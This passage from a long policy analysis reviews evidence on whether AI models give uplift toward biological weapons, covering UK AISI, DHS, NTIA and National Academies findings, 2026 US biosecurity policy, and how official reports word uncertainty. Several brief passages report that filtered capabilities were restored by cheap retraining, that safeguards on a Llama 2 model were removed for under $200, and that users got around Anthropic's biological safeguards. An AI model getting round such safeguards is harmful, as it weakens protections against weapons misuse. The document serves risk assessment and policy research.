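The researchers then restored the lost performance by training the models further on the missing viral families, which cost only about $80 in computing time even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "not durable" against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. AISI's summary for general readers, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls it "not necessarily durable", which is too mild given how little the retraining cost. AISI also notes there that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why it is safe to release a model openly.

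Neither study involved novices or laboratory work. AISI wrote in December 2025 that it aimed to publish more of its research on how people use models in the laboratory, but it had posted no such results on its blog by November 2026.

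## What United States government assessments concluded

Between April 2024 and March 2025, three bodies answered questions about AI and biological weapons raised by a US executive order, and their answers seem hard to reconcile. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote that AI tools might change the likelihood of a successful attack. The Commerce Department wrote that no current model helped more than the internet did. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the government, found that AI tools could already design toxins but not viruses.

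President Biden signed the order in October 2023. The three bodies drew on consultations, public comments and published research, and did not run a testing programme like AISI's. They also addressed different questions, which explains most of the apparent disagreement.

### Homeland Security: what "may" covers

The order required DHS to assess which AI models might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks and to make recommendations on their use. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it in June, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The office's head, Mary Ellen Callahan, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that the office concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because AI was further along in those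 fields and the Department of Energy was preparing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats.

The office gathered its evidence by consulting experts from the Department of Energy, AI companies, universities and outside testing organisations, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had asked what framework experts would use under the executive order to compare biological risk with and without AI tools. Press accounts of the finished report mention neither such a framework nor an experiment.

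DHS worded its conclusions cautiously. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes the department as saying that the spread of more capable AI tools "may lead to significant changes in the landscape of threats" over time, including by "influencing" the likelihood of a successful CBRN attack. An influence could also make an attack less likely. DHS added that known weaknesses in US biological and chemical security rules, combined with more use of AI, "could increase the likelihood" of dangerous research outcomes, whether intended or not. This claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of uplift, because weak rules would be a problem even if AI added almost nothing.

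DHS wrote that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" because of attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). DHS presented the risks as possible but the enhanced ability as a fact.

News reports and officials then stated the claim more strongly. When DHS published excerpts in April, Barr (2024) wrote for ABC News, in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, that AI "will make it easier" to carry out such attacks. Nextgov reported in June that public AI tools "could lower" the barrier for attackers seeking information. According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), the report argued that AI "lowers" the barrier to experiments on new molecules. Callahan told Nover that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors".

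In the same interview, however, Callahan said that she had become more sanguine after studying the subject, that physically making such weapons "remains hard", and that any threat from weapons of mass destruction was low-probability and high-impact. Axios reported that DHS also acknowledged that some chemical and biological AI models suffered from high failure rates, invented answers and doubtful data. DHS expected the models to become more accurate with further development.

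The recommendations are more specific than the findings. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, DHS wanted criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to disease, out of public databases that AI could train on. AISI's 2026 study of data filtering supports this emphasis on protecting data, because its researchers could undo the filtering only with the data it had removed.

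### The Commerce Department and open weights

The same order asked the Commerce Department to report on models with openly available weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. It based its findings in large part on this feedback.

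NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) asks whether open weights add risk, a narrower question than whether AI does. To count a risk as marginal, NTIA set three conditions:

- The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It had to come from future open models, over and above those that developers had already released.

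If 10% of beginners could complete a task with the internet, 30% with a closed chatbot and 32% with an open one, the open chatbot would give an uplift of 22 percentage points over the internet. NTIA would count only 2 of those points as marginal, or none if developers had already released an equally good open model. Comparing a new model with existing open models makes sense when deciding whether to restrict new releases, since nobody can withdraw the old ones. But it also means that AI could greatly increase what beginners can do even when the marginal risk is small under NTIA's test.

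NTIA concluded that current evidence was "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. The second claim is much harder to establish, since evidence could in principle show that restrictions were justified in 2024, but almost no evidence could show that they would never be justified. NTIA left open weights unrestricted by default, advising that "the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", as quoted in Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a law firm's summary.

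NTIA recognised the main weakness of this approach. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so proof that a model is dangerous might arrive too late to restrict it. NTIA therefore proposed collecting evidence, setting thresholds and staying ready to act. It also suggested watching the leading closed models, since open ones were likely to match them within months or years. On that reasoning, Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude Opus 4 helped people write better plans for acquiring biological weapons suggests that later open models may do the same.

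### A flat sentence with a contrary footnote

The report's passage on CBRN weapons, also online as part of NTIA's *Public Safety*, contradicts itself. NTIA first writes that it "remains unclear" how information from open models compares with what people can find through closed models and search engines. A few paragraphs later, it writes that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" over information on the internet.

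The only footnote to the second statement gives an exception rather than evidence: "One counterpoint is Google Alpha fold and predicting protein folding". AlphaFold is a biological AI tool, and NTIA had already distinguished such tools from chatbots because they can create new information. The statement can therefore be true only of chatbots, although NTIA wrote "no current models".

The evidence was too thin even for chatbots. Four of the passage's ten footnotes cite RAND's exercise, and none cites OpenAI's trial with GPT-4, which measured small but mostly positive gains. RAND's exercise is a poor test of open weights because RAND left its chatbots' safeguards in place. NTIA cites a study in which researchers removed the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. NTIA also warns that earlier evaluations might not cover all the available models.

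Within weeks, OpenAI published the GPT-4o results that Righetti later cited, in which novices did much better on long biology questions with the model than with only the internet. GPT-4o was already public when NTIA published its report in July, so their gain is hard to reconcile with "no uplift", even though it came from a written test. NTIA could have defended the weaker claim that no published study had shown a statistically significant uplift.

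The executive order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could easily become very good at dangerous tasks, such as substantially helping non-experts with CBRN weapons. If no current model gave non-experts any help with these weapons, a model could qualify only if someone could easily modify it to give that help, or if it was dangerous in another way, such as hacking.

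NTIA's discussion of what it did not know was better supported. It wrote that information might not be the biggest barrier to making a weapon, that someone would still need expertise and laboratory equipment, and that future studies should treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately.

### The National Academies' three questions

The executive order also called for a study of AI and biosecurity, which the Defense Department and the Army Research Office funded together with the National Academy of Sciences. An expert committee held public meetings between August and October 2024, and the National Academies published the resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025. Although the report was federally commissioned, its statements are not US government positions, and the National Academies state that its conclusions do not necessarily reflect the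 funders' views.

The committee studied AI tools trained on biological data. It used the symbol ∆AI for "capability uplift", meaning the risk these tools add to what biology already poses. This differs from uplift in a trial with people. The committee did not credit AI with everything an AI tool can do, because non-AI methods can already do some of it, such as predicting some traits of a virus.

It then divided the general worry about designing dangerous organisms into three tasks of increasing difficulty.

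| Task | The committee's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing simple molecules, such as toxins | Available tools can do it, but the harm would probably be local | Tools learned from a large, consistent public collection of protein structures |
| Changing an existing pathogen to make it more harmful | Tools may predict some very specific features | Data are limited and noisy, and the traits depend on many interacting factors |
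| Designing a virus from scratch | No available tool can do it | No known dataset could train such a tool |

The differences come mostly from the data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, covering about 200,000 protein sequences. Viruses are much harder because a model would have to learn how a genetic sequence affects the course of an infection, which also depends on the host. One public repository holds more than 15 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, but scientists have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. The committee also pointed to the harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Good data exist for these viruses, but researchers still use AI to propose many candidates and test them over repeated rounds, because the models cannot yet produce a working design in one step.

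The National Academies concluded that AI biological tools "currently cannot be used" to design and build complex, replicating agents with epidemic or pandemic potential, because scientists know too little about what makes pathogens virulent and have too little good data.

None of the international reports answers the question about biological tools as clearly, and the 2026 edition still called the effect on overall risk unclear. The reports had to assess tools, people and intentions together, so uncertainty about any one of them made the overall conclusion uncertain.

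The committee asked what a tool can produce, which experts can check. For example, one working design would disprove the statement "no available tool can do this." The committee also identified the data that tools lack, so it could say what would change its conclusions. It recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute follow an "if-then" strategy. If someone collects a certain kind of dataset, the agencies would watch for a certain capability, and if that capability appears, they would assess the risk and respond. Tracking new datasets would give them an earlier warning than waiting for new models.

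### Where the study overreaches, and how it has aged

The study's summary and third chapter differ on whether AI eases physical production. In the summary, the committee writes that AI tools "do not necessarily reduce" the obstacles to production. In the third chapter, it writes that the production bottleneck "is not affected" by what AI biological models can do. The summary's wording is more defensible, because the third chapter also says that AI helps researchers choose designs and so reduces the amount of laboratory testing. People still have to do the remaining laboratory work.

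The claim about viruses has also become harder to defend. In the summary, the committee wrote that no available tool could design "a virus" from scratch. A year later, the 2026 International AI Safety Report described an AI-designed virus that infects bacteria. This result does not contradict the committee's formal conclusion, which covers only agents with epidemic or pandemic potential. The broader sentence in the summary may be true only if "from scratch" is read strictly, to mean design with no existing example to work from, as the committee explained it.

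The sponsors asked about organisms that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic, but the committee also looked at local threats. This made its answers sound less reassuring, because the only harmful task it found that AI tools could already do, designing toxins, poses a local threat.

### Chatbots and novices are missing

The National Academies excluded chatbots and other general language models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, from their study. The committee named the MIT classroom exercise, RAND's exercise and OpenAI's trial only to explain that it would not assess them. It covered language models trained on biological data and considered how general chatbots might one day help people operate biological tools.

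The study therefore hardly addresses whether a chatbot lets a beginner do more, which is the question most of the other official reports focus on. The committee noted that exploiting current biological tools takes some expertise, and it considered whether AI agents might reduce the need for tacit knowledge in future, but it ran no trial and reviewed none in detail. This omission matters because, as the study's introduction notes, many dangerous pathogens already exist and someone could use them without further engineering. A chatbot that helped a novice work with a known pathogen would add to the risk even if no AI tool could design a new one.

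The committee also saw no classified information and did not try to assess who might want to carry out an attack, writing that the study is "not intended to be a threat assessment". It left out AI tools that might help with the later stages of an attack, such as release, because those tools do not depend on biological data. The study is good evidence that AI tools could not design a pandemic virus in early 2025, but it does not show that AI gives terrorists no help, because the committee did not examine that question.

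The committee recommended that federal agencies fund AI tools for developing vaccines and treatments, as well as more research on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Because a biological design does no harm until someone makes it, the committee considered screening an important checkpoint, though not yet an efficient one.

### Official wording in 2025 and 2026

In October 2024, while the committee was still at work, the Biden White House issued a national security memorandum that expanded government testing of AI models. According to the National Academies, it told the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models, covering among other things whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. It also told the institute and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to plan classified evaluations of chemical and biological threats. Because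 these evaluations would be classified, some of the US evidence was likely to remain unpublished.

The Trump administration's main early statement was the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. Its passage headed "Invest in Biosecurity" follows one on evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the biosecurity passage would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that do "robust" sequence screening and check their customers, and would create ways to enforce this. Such a rule could be worthwhile whether AI adds a lot or a little to the risk, so the plan could include it without estimating how much uplift AI gives.

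The intelligence agencies publish an annual threat assessment, most recently on 18 March 2026. According to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), it reflects the insights of the entire intelligence community. AI is a major subtheme, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) highlights its use in combat and its importance for economic competitiveness. AI's prominence in the assessment is weak evidence about biological weapons, because AI could be a serious military or economic concern without helping anyone develop them.

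The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, is the agency best placed to publish measurements. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leading American companies have agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and the tests cover biosecurity, chemical weapons and hacking. NIST also describes a team that evaluates the computational chemical and biological capabilities of AI systems. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. An earlier test by the US AI Safety Institute gave models specialist DNA software, but it did not measure how much the models help people (uplift) because the models worked alone.

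CAISI has published nothing on biology comparable to AISI's charts, which compare model scores with those of specialists. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that CAISI should also evaluate leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones.

Government policy in 2026 concentrated on laboratories and suppliers. In July, the White House issued a policy that stops federal funding for certain high-risk life sciences research. Officials will convene a group from several agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI overlap, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. On 5 November, the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA.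 It requires everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. These duties apply to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to AI developers.

The Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, describes both policies. Under the July policy, researchers may still develop models that could design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern", such as certain foreign countries, is involved. The policy does apply once they plan to create a dangerous agent from the results. Controlling the step from design to physical agent fits the National Academies' view that the risk arises only when someone makes the agent. The policy does less about chatbots that help novices with known pathogens, though DNA screening might still stop some attempts.

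The briefing makes only very cautious claims about the risk itself. It says that "some researchers argue" that AI may be misused to produce harmful compounds, that others have played down what AI can do in biology, and that AI-generated designs "may not be viable". It mentions uplift in one sentence, defining it as an AI model's ability to increase someone's knowledge or skills, and cites no study of it. It tells members of Congress that experts disagree, but not that researchers had by then measured uplift and found that it depended on the task.

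The briefing's most concrete example of misuse comes from a September 2026 Anthropic report. People had got around the company's biological safeguards, including those meant to keep out users in certain parts of the world. Anthropic described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant any harm. The case is evidence that safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show that the models helped these scientists do anything they couldn't already do.

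## How the reports express confidence, and what critics say is missing

Official statements about AI and biological weapons often depend on words such as "may", "some" and "unclear", which readers interpret differently. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists had the same problem earlier and gave their words fixed meanings.

### Two sets of defined terms

British intelligence analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which divides probability into seven ranges and gives each a term (*Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, UK government, 2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has its own likelihood scale, defined in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

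| UK intelligence term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
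| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scales share some words but define them differently. A British analyst who calls an event "likely" means it has a 55% to 75% chance, while an IPCC author means 66% to 100%, because the IPCC's ranges overlap. The British ranges have gaps between them, presumably so that analysts don't have to debate differences of a few percentage points.

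Both systems also separate how probable something is from how well founded the estimate is. A fair coin and a coin that nobody has examined might both get a 50% chance of landing heads, but the first estimate is much better founded. British analysts therefore add a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which takes account of their sources, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. American agencies have struggled with this distinction. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, analysts rarely used confidence levels explicitly before the controversy over a 2002 study of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. They then applied them inconsistently, and guidance often came only after something had gone wrong.

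The IPCC has authors grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, they can state a level of confidence, from very low to very high, or a probability. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two grades. In every case they must include in the chapter what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a "traceable account" of how they weighed the evidence.

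### The international report's undefined words

Bengio has said that the IPCC inspired the International AI Safety Report, but the report does not adopt the IPCC's vocabulary for likelihood and confidence. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report defines a scale for either in its opening pages or its biology section. The interim report described the same evidence as not "clear" in one place and not "strong" in another.

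The October 2025 update called the evidence "limited and contested", which is close, perhaps by accident, to the IPCC's category of limited evidence with low agreement. The IPCC would have stopped there, but the update went on to forecast that AI "could soon assist" users.

The 2026 report has a partial substitute. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues write that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have "robust empirical evidence", while the evidence for others comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They don't place biological weapons in either group. Each section on a risk also has a part headed "Evidence gaps", which lists what researchers have not yet studied but doesn't rate confidence in existing findings.

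### What a reader cannot recover

These documents have variously used "unclear" to mean that nobody had run a controlled study, that studies had found small or no differences, that nobody had studied laboratory work, and that secrecy or bans on testing had hindered assessment. A reader who sees the word in successive editions cannot tell whether researchers have learned anything in between. Readers may also take "unclear" to mean roughly fifty-fifty. The IPCC guards against this mistake by forbidding its authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

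The word "some" is vague about quantity. A reader told that AI lowers "some barriers" doesn't know whether these include the one that stops most attackers. "Some experts" could mean two people or half the field.

"Could" is worse because it confuses what a system is able to do with how likely anyone is to do it. The UK government warns its analysts against wording such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which implies a judgement without making it clear. Under the stricter *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, from the government's intelligence assessment office, analysts should explain any probability wording that is not on the scale and include contradictory information where it significantly affects a judgement. These standards do not bind scientific reports, but if they did, the Key Information on biology in the 2025 report would have had to mention the trials that found no significant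 improvement.

Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that writers can word a finding to minimise either false positives, which are reported effects that do not exist, or false negatives, which are real effects that a study missed. "No significant effect" protects against false positives, while "cannot rule out" protects against false negatives, which worry companies more when they are deciding on safeguards. A developer and a sceptic can therefore describe the same trial in opposite-sounding phrases without disagreeing about the data.

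Defining probability terms helps less than one might hope. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to put a number on the probability terms in sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. The answers differed considerably from the official meanings, even when people had the definitions available, and the differences were related to their politics and their views on climate change. People tended to interpret extreme terms as less extreme than intended, so they took "very likely" to mean well under 90%. In a later study covering more than 20 countries, people's interpretations were closer to the official meanings when the numerical range was printed beside the word. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may also adjust a term according to how serious they think the consequences are. That is a particular concern for a report on weapons that could start a pandemic.

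### One invented trial, two true descriptions

Suppose that researchers give a harmless laboratory task to two groups of 10 people. In the group with only the internet, 25% finish the task. In the group that also has an AI system, 50% do. (Ten people cannot split exactly this way, but two or three successes in the first group would lead to the same conclusion.)

The difference is 25 percentage points. To see how far chance could have moved it, the researchers calculate its standard error, which depends on the two success rates and the size of the groups:

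√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 10 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.21

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result, so it runs from about −16 to +66 points. The data are compatible with an AI system lowering the success rate by 16 points, making no difference, or raising it by 66 points.

A developer could truthfully announce that AI doubled the success rate, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that the trial found no significant effect because the interval includes zero. Readers need the two rates, the group sizes and the interval to see that both statements describe the same result.

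A larger trial would separate them. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real, which they call 80% power. For a simple comparison of two rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.25² ≈ 55

The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 80% power, and the 0.25 at the end is the difference to detect. With only 10 people in each group, the trial would detect a real difference of this size about one time in five.

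The number of participants a trial needs also depends heavily on how hard the task is. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the people with only the internet finished the central tasks. Detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% power would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had. A firm answer about difficult laboratory work therefore requires either a much larger trial or an outcome that more people can achieve, such as the intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues recorded.

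The biology sections of the 2025 and 2026 reports give no group sizes, success rates or confidence intervals for any uplift trial. The 2026 section is more precise about software, reporting to one decimal place the share of high-risk biological tools that are fully open source.

### The asterisk and company evidence

Both full editions put an asterisk beside references linked to the AI industry. In the 2025 report, it marks reports published by for-profit AI companies and preprints with at least 50% of their authors working for one. Bengio says the classification relies only on listed affiliations and is not exhaustive. The 2026 report raises the threshold to more than half of the authors and refers to "papers" in general.

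The biology sections compare language models with the internet or with human experts in 13 passages and charts, six in the 2025 report and seven in the 2026 report. These comparisons are one way to see how much the sections depend on such sources. The count excludes summary bullets, which carry no references, and statements about biological AI tools.

| References cited | 2025 report | 2026 report |
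|---|---|---|
| Only asterisked | o1's plans beat experts' plans; o1 gave details that experts could not find online; o1's laboratory instructions beat experts' | Novices find information faster than by searching; Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4; a chart of models nearing or passing expert scores |
| Asterisked and others | Earlier models no better than the internet for planning | Earlier trials found little or no effect; AI gives "substantially more" help than the internet |
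| None asterisked | Novices plan faster than with the internet; laboratory plans no better than those from the internet | o3 outperforms 94% of experts; some experts think AI makes weapons development somewhat easier |

Six of the 13 comparisons depend entirely on company sources, and three more depend on them in part. Dividing the passages differently might change the total slightly, but not the pattern. The unmarked sources that favour AI are the classroom exercise at MIT, the Virology Capabilities Test and a report cited for expert opinion. Neither the exercise nor the test compared people with and without a model, so Anthropic's is the only positive result from such a comparison in these two sections. The company evidence is mixed, since OpenAI and Meta supplied two of the three trials that the 2025 report cites as finding no significant improvement.

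Some sources with industry involvement have no asterisk. The AlphaFold 3 paper, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, is unmarked in both editions. The 2025 rule does not cover it because it appeared in the journal *Nature* and was not a preprint, but the wording of the 2026 rule would seem to include it. Two online posts by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry consortium, are also unmarked in 2026. The asterisk depends on who wrote or published a study, so a trial with industry funding and independent authors need not have one.

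The mark also doesn't show which way a source is likely to be biased. A company might play down a danger to avoid costly safeguards, or play it up to make its model look powerful. Excluding company evidence would mean losing tests of models without safeguards, which outsiders can rarely run. Fuller disclosure is a more practical remedy. Righetti, who criticised OpenAI's tests in 2024, and Bommasani, a member of the writing group, helped propose STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations transparently. Bengio and colleagues cite it in the 2026 report and acknowledge that results are reported with "varying levels of detail" or not at all.

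### Proposals for a different method

The IPCC's method is an obvious model for the series, but *Medium confusion*, an article from Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers, criticizes its number of scales. Readers have to follow one for probability, others for evidence and agreement, and then "yet another scale" that combines those two. The article also notes that the IPCC volume on the effects of climate change did not use the defined probability terms very often, and that grades for evidence and agreement were more common. A biology section would probably look much the same, because most of its findings concern what people might do.

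The IPCC's rules would not currently produce a probability for the largest question, whether AI has made a biological attack more likely. Where a process is poorly understood or impossible to measure, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to grade the evidence and the level of agreement, and to explain which factors matter. This would help readers modestly, because a rating such as "limited evidence, low agreement" at least shows why a matter is unclear.

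Another proposal is to ask each author to write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts. Mastrandrea and colleagues, who suggest this, warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can become anchored on previous versions. The drafting rules allow for noted objections, but neither biology section contains one. The 2025 contributors acknowledged major disagreements, while the 2026 introduction says only that contributors "differ on some points".

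The sceptics and the worried experts in the 2026 writing group may have agreed on the word "mixed" while holding very different views of the risk. Something similar happened in 1951, when American intelligence officials agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

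Publishing the spread of individual estimates would show such differences. The main objection is that the writing group covers many subjects, and a labour economist's estimate of biological risk is not very informative. If only the people who drafted the section gave estimates, there would be few of them, but a few conflicting estimates are still more informative than one adjective.

The series has started to use quantitative estimates, but not in its biology section. For the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, and with the OECD on scenarios for 2030. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal if they are severe or irreversible, which is a reason to want such estimates. The word "could" applies to a yearly risk of one in a hundred and to one in a hundred thousand, though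 a policymaker might respond very differently to the two.

Numbers also let readers check experts' forecasts against results. The forecasts for the laboratory trial, for example, were too high for both groups. That is a reason to distrust expert forecasts in this field, but asking for numbers is still useful because nobody could have scored a prediction that AI "may help some novices".

Breaking the risk into steps would make the estimates easier to check. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to rate a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that chatbots improve a novice's written plan, and thinks that if they do, the better plan has a 30% chance of leading to more success in the laboratory. The chance that both hold is 24%. Another expert might accept the first figure and reject the second, but a single rating for "biological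 uplift" would not show that they disagree only about the laboratory step.

The argument against numerical probabilities is that they look more exact than they are. The UK government gives this reason for having its analysts use words instead of figures such as 55%, since most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. The objection is a serious one for biological weapons, because attacks are rare, attackers keep their difficulties secret, and any probability would be largely a matter of judgement. People also repeat numbers without their qualifications, as they did with the 72% for o1's plans and the 94% for o3.

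But the UK government still ties its words to numerical ranges, so it objects to falsely precise decimals rather than to defined terms. The IPCC matches the precision of a statement to what researchers know. Its authors give a range if researchers know one. If researchers know only the direction of an effect, authors give that and, where possible, their confidence in it. By February 2026, controlled comparisons supported the claim that AI helps with written biology tasks, but not that it helps with laboratory work. For laboratory work, a future edition could print the range that Hong and colleagues estimated, from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.
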